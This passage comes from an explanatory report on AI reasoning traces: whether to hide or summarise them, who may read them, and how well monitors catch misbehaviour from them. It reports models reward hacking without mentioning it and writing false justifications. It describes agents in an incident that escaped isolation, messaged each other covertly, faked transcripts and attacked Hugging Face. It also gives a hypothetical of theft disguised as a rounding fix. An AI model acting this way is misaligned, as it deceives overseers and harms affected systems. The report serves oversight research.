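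| Rating out of 5 | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The reasoning that people found easiest to follow was among the least useful for training a second model, and R1's was the most tiring to read even though DeepSeek had already worked on its readability. The experiment tested what a second model learns from a trace, not how well the original model reasons, but it still gives a developer reason to doubt that one text can be both easy to read and useful for training.

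### Which harms need an audience

Bad content in a trace can hurt the reader, help someone who wants to misuse it, or embarrass the company that made the model. These harms call for different responses.

Almost all the harm raw traces do to readers comes from displaying them. A confusing or frightening trace can't mislead or upset a user who never sees it, and a developer can show that user a more readable summary or critique without changing the trace. The exception is a mistake that carries over into the answer, like o1's invented rule about study plans. In that case, the developer needs to fix the answer.

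Misuse also depends on whether traces are shown, but less completely, because attackers can sometimes extract hidden ones. Developers therefore have a reason to consider training traces to leave out dangerous instructions and private data, or at least to filter what leaves the system and limit who can read stored traces. Qiao and colleagues found that answers leaked nearly as often as traces, which suggests starting with the answers.

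Avoiding embarrassment is the worst reason to train a trace, though perhaps a common one. The online essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* notes that OpenAI's 2025 paper on penalising bad thoughts included no examples from o3, and speculates that the company found them embarrassing. There is no direct evidence for that motive, but a public-relations team would want to remove a line such as "So we can lie", even though a monitor needs such lines most.

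Confusing text is less of a problem for an automated monitor than for a person, partly because a program doesn't get tired or frustrated. GPT-4o caught nearly all instances of the two common cheats in OpenAI's frontier run without having to work out which sentence had caused which. Private vocabulary is the more serious risk, because a monitor that takes "watchers" to mean ordinary spectators could miss the point of a sentence that is otherwise in plain English. Developers can look for such words by comparing their frequency in traces and in ordinary text, as researchers did with o3, but someone still has to read the traces to learn what the words mean.

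## What users lose when reasoning is hidden or summarised

Hiding a trace prevents most of the harm it could do to a reader, but the reader also loses anything useful in it. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff when it released o1 with its reasoning traces hidden in September 2024.

### How leaving a trace alone leads to hiding it

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company did not want users to see o1's reasoning traces directly. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the traces, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if the model could express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so it ruled out training the traces to comply with its policies or to please users. Without that training, a trace may contain things the company would never allow in an answer.

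The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding traces had disadvantages but didn't name them. It tried to make up for part of the loss by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. ChatGPT users saw a summary that a model had written.

A company has no technical need to hide an untrained trace. It could publish the text with a warning, or withhold only the worst passages. OpenAI hid o1's traces even though deliberative alignment had already shaped them, so o1 is not a clear example of leaving traces untrained.

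Hiding reasoning traces does make it easier to leave them untrained, though. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a newsletter essay from mid-2025, suggests that OpenAI feared disclosure would create an incentive to moderate traces during training. If millions of people could read the traces, some would complain about rude or alarming ones, and the easiest response would be to train the model not to produce them.

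### What the companies have shown since o1

Developers who built software on o1 through OpenAI's API got neither the trace nor a summary. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed R1's whole trace to everyone. Asimov Addendum says this feature was hugely popular and put pressure on Western companies to follow. The next month OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. A news report, *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), says the company's earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong.

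Anthropic was more open at first, and showed users the model's thinking when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It said this would help people understand and check answers, help researchers look for deception, and be interesting in its own right. It warned that the thinking might sound detached, because the character training used for answers had not been applied to it. In the rare cases where a trace contained something dangerous, Anthropic hid that part from users but didn't stop the model from thinking it. So a company can leave a model fairly free in its reasoning and still publish nearly all of it.

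With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarise long reasoning traces, though it said most were short enough to show in full. Google moved Gemini from raw thoughts to summaries at about the same time. By August 2026, the Claude and OpenAI APIs returned only summaries, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026).

All three companies also send developers the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the developers can't read. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the developer's program receives an encrypted block and sends it back with each new request, so the company doesn't have to store it. The model can then continue from its earlier reasoning.

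Hiding reasoning traces complicates developers' work. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that OpenAI's newer API exists largely to work around the company's decision to conceal traces, since reasoning models perform poorly through the older, simpler one. He objects to OpenAI presenting the workaround as an improvement, though not necessarily to the secrecy itself. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that by November 2026, if a developer edited an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API had started dropping the reasoning that followed it.

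None of this applies to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads and runs one can see every token it writes. These models include R1 and OpenAI's own GPT-OSS. *What Is Reasoning* (2026), a developer's essay, expresses gratitude for this access but says that such traces can be long and confusing, which is "probably a good reason" to keep them out of the normal display. Open weights guarantee access to the trace, but they don't guarantee that it is untrained, and R1's trace was shaped by training.

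### What users and developers can no longer do

Most simply, a user who can't see a model's reasoning can't find the step where an answer went wrong. One programmer found that o3-mini could almost do what he needed but kept failing at one apparently easy part, and he couldn't find a fix from its answers alone. He then gave the task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose thinking he could read, and soon realised that o3-mini wasn't leaving enough room to carry out the right algorithm.

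He was an expert looking for a specific fault. Ordinary users probably lose less, since R1's raw traces didn't help participants in Palod and colleagues' study catch wrong answers. A trace is more useful to someone who already suspects a mistake and knows the subject.

Developers also pay for text they can't inspect. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out that OpenAI billed hidden reasoning as output and that it suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens of it for suitable prompts. o1-preview's total output was limited to 32,768 tokens, so this would leave 7,768 for the answer. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the hidden part would cost 25 cents a prompt. The API reports how many reasoning tokens a request used, but a developer can't tell whether the model spent them checking its work or repeating itself. Willison called hiding the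 reasoning "a big step backwards" for developers.

The loss is greater with agents. O'Shei argues that a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that seeing it can let someone stop a destructive action before it happens. OpenAI still shows customers the agent's tool use, but this gives them much the same information as the actions-only monitor had in OpenAI's frontier training run, and that monitor missed far more cheats than the one that also read the traces. If a similar gap exists in ordinary use, the developer can monitor an agent better than the customer who pays for its trace.

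A developer could return some of this benefit without publishing the traces, by running its own monitor on them and alerting the customer whose agent triggered a warning. The customer would have to trust the monitor, but that is a smaller loss than having no warning.

### What outside evaluators may read

Independent evaluators need traces more than most users do, because they are trying to find out whether a model hides things, but they have little power to demand access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British government testing bodies as voluntary. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it had the full traces of Anthropic's models but not those of GPT-5. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) reported that the institute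 might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month.

OpenAI later gave the institute full traces but, according to Exame, temporarily asked it to process them only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The choice of monitor matters because the monitor is typically another frontier model, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, and models from one family may share blind spots. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, 4% of violations get past both, but if they miss the same cases, 20% do. An evaluator limited to OpenAI's models is likely to be closer to the second case.

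Comparing models also becomes awkward. If an OpenAI model has to read GPT traces while another model reads Claude's, a difference in the number of flags might come from the models reading the traces. The evaluator could use the OpenAI model for both, but then one company's model would be judging a rival's.

OpenAI's motive may have been commercial, since having Claude read GPT's traces would normally mean sending them to Anthropic, a competitor. But the institute could have read them with an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending them to another company, so the restriction was broader than secrecy required.

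OpenAI's newer arrangements with private assessors have a similar weakness. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and they will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect any reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

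Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. However, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold material to protect intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Raw traces could easily fall under both restrictions. A report on whether traces reveal subversion would be much less convincing if it couldn't quote any, although Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

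Some other complaints have little to do with traces. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

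### What a summary keeps and leaves out

The usual remedy for hidden reasoning is a summary. After the reasoning model writes its trace, a second model, typically cheaper and less capable, condenses it and leaves out anything the company doesn't want to show. The user sees this summary with the answer. In principle, the company can make the summary as polite and tidy as it likes without putting any training pressure on the trace.

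Summaries also need monitoring. In its safety document for o1, OpenAI warned that summaries in ChatGPT were another place where the model might break the company's content policies. The second model, which writes the summary, can also misinterpret the reasoning or leave out something important. Users can't check for either problem, and Asimov Addendum complained in 2025 that outsiders had no tools for assessing how faithful a summary was to the full trace.

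A 2026 paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, directly compares hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the summaries that users would have seen. On programming problems, Claude's full traces were about five times as long as the summaries. For a closer reading, the researchers used problems from the 2025 AIME and kept only traces whose length was within 5% of the figure the API had reported, which left 18 from Opus and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Language models picked out possible discrepancies between traces and summaries, and the researchers then inspected every pair themselves.

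One summary kept only the model's thoughts about how to format the answer. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. It may have remembered the answer, since the problems were public, or worked it out without writing the steps down. Either way, a summary that presented only the derivation would mislead a user about how the model reached the answer.

The sample is small and contains only maths problems, on which the models had little reason to misbehave. It shows that summaries can lose important information, but not how often they would lose a sign of cheating. As a rough estimate, if a summariser kept a random fifth of a trace's sentences, an admission that appeared once would survive 20% of the time, and at least one of three separate admissions would survive about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Real summarisers don't choose at random, so what they keep depends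 a lot on their instructions. One told to explain the solution would probably drop a passing remark about the tests, while one told to report anything suspicious might keep it.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues, who tested how much summaries and traces help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the strength of the reader and whether the reader could see the prompt, so a test with one monitor is a poor guide to what a customer with a weaker model would lose. A company that wants customers to rely on its summaries should run the same monitor on full traces and on summaries, using runs known to include misbehaviour, and publish the recall for both.

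Summaries can mislead professionals too. METR's investigation of a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved so much material that the three researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or lacked key details. People will have to rely on model-written summaries of long traces even when they have full access. Unlike ordinary users, though, the METR team could check the original material when a summary looked doubtful.

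### How ratings of a summary can put pressure on the trace

A summary protects the trace from pressure only if nobody's opinion of the summary gets back into training. Suppose a company trains its model on users' ratings, and users see the summary next to the answer. Their rating then depends on both:

R = rating(answer, summary(trace))

The score depends on the trace even though no grader reads it, because a different trace would have produced a different summary. Training therefore makes traces that lead to higher-scoring summaries more common.

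Suppose a model writes eight equally good replies to a customer. In four of the traces it remarks that the customer has misunderstood the contract, and the summaries shown to users include this remark. Users find the remark condescending and rate those replies 0.6 instead of 0.8. The mean rating is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, replies without the remark have an advantage of +1 and replies with it have an advantage of −1. Because the answers are equally good, the training signal depends entirely on what the model wrote in its trace.

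A summary that reports more of the model's unwelcome thoughts is more useful to users, but it also does more damage to the trace because more of their disapproval feeds back into training. Using a separate model to write the summary doesn't prevent this, because the reward still goes to the model that wrote the trace.

A company can keep users' reactions to reasoning summaries out of training by collecting ratings from people who see only the answer, or by excluding any conversation in which the user saw a summary. The second option discards a lot of data, since summaries are now a normal part of the product. OpenAI's 2024 decision not to train user preferences onto the trace would mean little unless it also covered ratings from users who saw summaries.

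### How much of the loss is due to monitoring

Companies would have a reason to hide traces even if nobody wanted to monitor them. A rival can train its own model to imitate another model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and traces are especially useful for this because they can contain steps that the answer omits. In 2024, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as a reason for hiding traces, and the concern has since grown.

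OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort that summer to extract hidden reasoning from its models. Tom's Hardware reports that the effort involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and that OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, at its core. The requests may not have succeeded. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

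OpenAI also presents secrecy as a safety measure. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which it published in November, argues that a copy can learn skills in areas such as hacking or biology without inheriting the original's safeguards. To test how much traces contribute, OpenAI trained identical student models on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive security. Some students got the exact traces, while others got only the answers, summaries and tool use that customers normally see.

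The results only partly support hiding traces. After the first stage of training, student models with exact traces usually did better than those without them. After a further stage, they were ahead only with the most computing power tested, and the other students did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI still concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of hacking skills. But a rival can evidently learn a lot from what OpenAI already shows, so publishing the traces might give away less than the company's precautions suggest.

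For the monitorability tax, what matters is whether the company would publish its traces if it felt free to clean them up. Let V be the value to users of seeing full traces, and p the probability that the company would publish them once it had trained them to be presentable. If it now hides them all, the expected loss that belongs to the tax is

p · V

If full traces would be worth $1 million a year to a company's customers, and there is a 5% chance that the company would publish traces cleaned up by training, then leaving them untrained costs those customers $50,000 a year in expectation. Customers would lose the other $950,000 anyway, because the company would have kept the traces secret. The $50,000 figure is probably too high, because it assumes that cleaned-up traces would be as informative as untrained ones.

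For the leading closed models, p is probably low. OpenAI hid o1's traces even though it had shaped them, and in 2026 it was still strengthening its defences against attempts to extract reasoning. In an internal test, attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt worked 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that works this hard to hide its traces is unlikely to publish them just because they have become more polite. DeepSeek had less reason to hide R1's traces because it was giving the whole model away.

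Both motives for hiding traces also leave room for compromise. Asimov Addendum proposes that businesses using AI in critical work get full traces, that safety researchers get enough to test their methods, and that regulators be able to audit decisions. Contracts could forbid these readers from training models on the traces, and professionals are less likely than the public to take offence at an untidy one. Such access would restore much of what the people best able to use traces lose when they are hidden, without requiring the company to train the traces.

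## Whether unfaithful reasoning still helps a monitor

A company that hides its traces from users can still monitor them, and it accepts the drawbacks of leaving them untrained in the hope of better monitoring. Sceptics doubt that it gains much. Models often omit from their traces something that plainly changed their answer, so even untrained traces may be a poor monitoring tool.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

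The sceptics' main evidence comes from hint tests like those in the experiments on length penalties. Suppose researchers ask a model which of Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune has the shortest day. Without a hint, it correctly picks Jupiter. They then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Saturn. This time the model writes in its trace that gas giants spin quickly and that Saturn's rotation flattens it at the poles, and answers Saturn. Both facts are true, but the trace omits the professor's opinion, which changed the answer, so the test counts the trace as unfaithful.

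Anthropic ran tests of this kind on two reasoning models in April 2025. According to Exame, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A monitor that searched Claude's traces for the hint would have missed three quarters of the cases where Claude used one.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. Choosing these answers was a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that in most environments the models learned to choose the hinted answer almost every time but mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

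The false arguments are more worrying than the omissions, because a convincing argument for Saturn might lead a monitor to drop a correct suspicion, whereas a trace that leaves out the professor just gives it no help. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to exploit its grader without mentioning the exploit in its trace, even when nothing penalises mentioning it.

It is less clear that models would omit serious misbehaviour from their traces as often. Copying a hinted letter takes no planning, and the model can reread the hint in the prompt whenever it writes a token, so it doesn't need to repeat it in the trace. But to disable a company's tests without breaking anything else, a model has to work out a plan somewhere. In OpenAI's frontier run, where cheating meant finding and exploiting weaknesses in the code, a monitor that could read the traces caught 95% of cases of the two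 common cheats.

A hint can also shape a trace that never mentions it, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. In the planet example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to think about Saturn's rotation, which may have led it to the answer. The trace would then be incomplete, but its steps would still have helped produce the answer. Those steps are of some use to a monitor that checks the argument, since it could detect that they never compare Saturn with Jupiter, but they don't help a monitor detect whether somebody's opinion swayed the model.

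How much a 25% admission rate matters depends on what the developer wants the monitor for. If the monitor has to block each harmful action, missing three-quarters of them is very bad. If the developer wants to discover that a model has a bad habit, a few admissions are enough. With ten independent cases, the chance that at least one trace mentions the cause is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The cases may not be independent, though. If a model never mentions a particular kind of influence, a monitor won't find a mention of it by reading more cases.

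### Whether a trace has to be an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues argue that a transformer does much of its work in parallel, across many components, so a step-by-step trace can't be relied on to describe it. For example, a model may write down a wrong intermediate result and then continue with the right one, with no mention of the correction. Some other part of the network must have supplied the correct number. Barez and colleagues want researchers to test a trace against what happens inside the model before treating it as an account of the model's reasoning.

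Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues go further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They think even the word "reasoning" misleads people, because text can help a model reach an answer without meaning what a reader takes it to mean. Part of their evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Some were trained on traces unrelated to the maze in question, and they solved about as many mazes as models trained on correct traces.

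These are good reasons not to show users a trace as the explanation of an answer, but they count for less against monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that every partial view of a model, such as a list of its actions or a record of one layer's activations, leaves out most of the computation. A monitor needs only enough information to predict whether the model is misbehaving. If traces that mention fudging a test usually come before fudged tests, the monitor can use them, even if the mention is a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the network.

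The objection still has some force. If the model can cheat just as well without writing the sentence, a small change in training could remove the sentence without stopping the cheating. A trace is more reliable evidence when the model can't misbehave without writing it.

### Reasoning that is too hard to do silently

Two 2025 replies to the hint tests rely on this point. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran a test like Anthropic's with more complicated hints. A model can copy "the answer is C" without writing out any work, but if it needs a long calculation to find the letter, it normally has to write the calculation down. METR found that when a hint was too complex to use without written reasoning, the traces almost always showed the work, even where they would have failed a strict test of faithfulness.

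Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the same distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, separating traces that rationalise an answer the model could have reached without them from traces that do part of the computation. When they made a harmful task hard enough to need written reasoning, the models' traces revealed what they were doing. The models could learn to evade a monitor, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed human-written strategies or repeated optimisation against that monitor.

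The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The misbehaviour is too hard for this particular model to plan silently. A more capable model can do more within a single pass through the network, and AISI already finds that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.
- The model writes its steps in a form the monitor can read, not in a private code.
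- The trace is the only place where the model can do this work. An agent that can save notes to a file or send messages to other agents has other places to write, so a monitor has to read those too.
- The steps that the model needs to write are also the ones that give it away.

The last assumption seems the weakest. Suppose an agent wants to alter a payroll program so that a few cents from each payment go to another account. It may have to write out how the program rounds numbers and which function to change, but it could describe the change as a fix for a rounding bug and never mention stealing. A monitor that looks for admissions of bad intent would miss this, though one that understands payroll software might catch it.

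Let q be the share of misbehaviour that the model can't plan without writing. A monitor's overall recall is then

r = q · r_written + (1 − q) · r_silent

where r_written is its recall on that share and r_silent is its recall on the rest. Take 95% for r_written and 25% for r_silent, borrowing loosely from OpenAI's coding run and Anthropic's hint test. If 80% of the misbehaviour needs written planning, overall recall is 81%. If only 40% does, it is 53%. Most hint tests measure r_silent, so they can't tell a developer much about r without some estimate of q. Nobody has a good one for real deployments, and q will tend to fall as models improve.

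### Comparing traces with actions

The most direct way to find out whether traces help is to give the same monitor different views of the same runs. *Monitoring Monitorability* did this across the 13 evaluations OpenAI introduced in December 2025. The hard part is knowing the truth about each run without relying on the trace, and the researchers used three approaches to establish it.

| Kind of test | How the researchers establish the truth | Example |
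|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt and see whether behaviour changes | Does a patient's own guess sway the model's diagnosis? |
| Process | Experts list the known routes to a correct answer | Which theorem did the model use? |
| Outcome-property | The output itself settles the matter | Did the model tamper with tests that no honest solution could pass? |

One process question asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, is moving if it travels 1,000 metres and lives for two millionths of a second. Dividing the distance by the time gives a speed faster than light, so a correct answer has to use relativity. Experts listed three ways to solve the problem, and the monitor checks for signs of any of them.

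In the intervention tests, the monitor is always told that the model received the changed prompt, even when it didn't, so the monitor can't get the right answer just by identifying which prompt the model had. It has to find evidence that the change influenced what the model did.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying its recall by its true negative rate, the share of innocent runs that it correctly leaves alone:

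score = recall × true negative rate

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but a true negative rate of zero, so its score, the product of the two, is 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it can be used to compare models that cheat at different rates. A monitor that catches 99% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones scores 0.98 whether half of all runs involve cheating or only 1% do. The share of its flags that are correct, however, falls from 99% in the first case to 50% in the second.

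Hint tests need an adjustment, because a model sometimes picks the hinted answer by luck. Suppose a model chooses the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least the difference, so the minimum share of the hinted answers that it caused is

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

A monitor gets full credit for recall if it attributes the answer to the hint in at least 71% of those answers. If it does so in 50%, its recall counts as 0.50/0.71, or about 0.71. This threshold is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full credit. The process tests are also lenient because they measure only recall and assume a true negative rate of 1.

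For OpenAI's own models, a monitor given only the trace did much better at every level of reasoning effort tested than one given everything else, including tool calls, their results and the final answer. A monitor given both generally did best. Monitors given only actions or very short traces usually scored so low that the researchers doubt developers could rely on them to keep future systems safe. The strong performance of trace-only monitors is hard to reconcile with the view that traces are useless because they are unfaithful.

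Traces helped monitors less with some models than with others. On the tests that needed no tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were the least monitorable of any model compared, which fits its poor record on hints, although its actions alone were relatively informative. But every monitor in the study was an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's agents may have scored better partly because their wording is similar to the monitors' own.

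The weakest results came from behaviour that needs little thought. In the Scruples test, a model reads a real anecdote from an online forum and judges whether its author was in the wrong. The researchers then present the user as the author, or add the user's opinion, and check whether the model's judgement changes. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on this test. A model can side with the user without any step it would need to write down.

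In another test, Flaky-tools, the researchers make a task impossible by removing an image or causing every tool to fail. The misbehaviour is pretending to have finished, or failing to admit that the task couldn't be done. This was the only output-based test in which the team found real misbehaviour that the monitor could not have caught from the trace. A moderate search of the others found only misses that seemed to come from wrong or ambiguous labels. *Monitoring Monitorability* explains that telling this kind of lie probably requires no reasoning, which fits the necessity argument.

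False alarms lowered many of the other scores. For instance, when a model tried to sabotage code and failed, the monitor often flagged the attempt, but the run was labeled innocent. The team filtered out some of these cases. It expects fewer false alarms in ordinary use, and says they haven't been a big obstacle when it monitors for deception in its staff's use of Codex.

A larger doubt is whether the sabotage tests are realistic. In these tests, researchers instruct the model to carry out a malicious task alongside its normal one, then hide that instruction from the monitor. A model told to sabotage may write about it more freely than one with its own reasons for doing so. Models may also recognise the tests. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, far more often than in real use. Only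 the traces could have shown this suspicion, but the suspicion makes the results of such tests harder to apply elsewhere.

### What traces added to the Hugging Face inquiry

An incident in July 2026 gave investigators a chance to use reasoning traces to study unstaged misbehaviour. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

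METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning trace.

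METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader for their test worked. Someone who saw only the break-in might have guessed that they were after the answers. The test asked each agent to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove it had succeeded. Many of the agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, so they already had the answers. But they wrongly believed that the grader would also read their transcripts to check how they had got them.

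Because the attack grew out of impossible tasks and a mistaken belief about grading, preventing another one calls for better tasks as well as better security. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding the answers.

The traces also show that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent decided to stay out because it thought another agent's activity was malicious. A monitor that saw only its actions couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen to stay out or had never understood what was going on.

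Some agents found a way to make a transcript display one command while they ran a different one. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful fakes of this kind, all on a small scale. Monitoring actions works only if the record of them is accurate. In these cases, the agents' reasoning about how to fake the record also helped investigators understand what the agents had done.

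The agents left all this extensive evidence even though they expected a grader to read their transcripts. They may have assumed that the grader would see their commands but not their reasoning, or they may have been unable to coordinate such a complicated project without writing about it.

The agents also explained themselves in their messages, so it is hard to say how much the traces contributed to the inquiry's success. Nobody repeated the investigation without the traces to see which conclusions would still hold. The traces were also hard to read. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. In some of the passages they paraphrased, they marked words whose meaning they weren't sure of.

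The inquiry therefore supports keeping traces for use after an incident. Stopping an attack while it is happening is harder, because a monitor has to reach the right conclusion quickly and without three researchers to correct it.

### When a trace misleads the monitor

In an AISI simulation, a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning traces. This result should worry supporters of trace monitoring more than any other. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. The simulation involved no real systems.

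According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) doesn't give the number of records in the comparison or explain why the monitor did worse. With 20 records, a rise in the miss rate from 19% to 51% would mean about six more misses, which could depend on a few unusual cases. With 2,000 records, it would be strong evidence about this scenario, but only for one monitor and one agent.

Several explanations are plausible. The monitor may have accepted innocent-sounding reasons the traces gave for the violations, like the false arguments in Anthropic's experiment. A monitor from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots or be especially likely to accept its reasoning. Or the traces may have been so long that the monitor paid less attention to the suspicious action. A developer could test these explanations by using a monitor from another family or replacing the traces with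 irrelevant text of the same length.

The monitor may also have become more cautious about flagging anything. The two miss rates don't show what happened to false alarms, and a monitor that raises fewer flags will usually miss more violations as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that it wrongly flagged 40% of innocent records when it saw only actions and 2% when it also saw traces. The score from *Monitoring Monitorability* would be almost the same in both cases:

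actions only: 0.81 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49

traces and actions: 0.49 × 0.98 ≈ 0.48

If false alarms fell, the traces would have changed the monitor's threshold for flagging, and the developer could tell it to flag more readily. If false alarms stayed the same or rose, the traces made the monitor worse.

The AISI result doesn't invalidate the earlier ones. The traces in OpenAI's frontier coding run helped the monitor because the model stated plainly in them that it was cheating. A more capable agent may write more persuasive traces or misbehave in ways that are easier to justify. The evidence is mixed even for the newest models. Mowshowitz expects trace monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but accepts that monitors which see both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

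A developer can limit the damage by running two separate monitors, one that sees only actions and one that sees both traces and actions, and investigating whenever either flags a problem. In the AISI simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of violations, because the actions-only monitor doesn't see the trace and so can't be misled by it. If the two monitors' misses were independent, both would have missed only about 10% of violations (0.19 × 0.51). They probably wouldn't be independent, especially if the same model did both jobs. The developer would also have to pay for two monitors and handle the false alarms from each.

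*Monitoring Monitorability* suggests a similar combination of monitors for the opposite problem, where the final answer misleads the monitor. OpenAI found a few cases in its frontier training runs where text in an agent's final answer had fooled the monitor. The text seemed meant to fool a reward model. Monitors that see different parts of a run may make different mistakes, so a lie in the answer might not fool a monitor that reads only the trace.

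Separate monitors help much less when the actions look harmless. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, describes research suggesting that monitors may miss misbehaviour when the best evidence of it is in the model's reasoning. The payroll agent that calls its theft a rounding fix might be such a case. An actions-only monitor would see a small, tidy code change, and a monitor with the trace would see a sensible reason for it. To catch the theft, someone would have to check where the missing cents went.

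## How much training it takes to spoil a trace

Training can remove information that a monitor needs from a reasoning trace, and developers have trained on traces by mistake more than once. Those mistakes are useful evidence, because no company would deliberately damage a flagship model's traces to study the effect. If a little training pressure does no harm, developers can safely shape traces a little. But leaving traces alone won't be enough to keep them informative if they become less revealing even when nobody grades them.

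### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Large companies train their models in many environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and different teams build different environments. In some, another language model grades each attempt. If someone gives that grader the whole transcript instead of just the output, the trace can affect the score.

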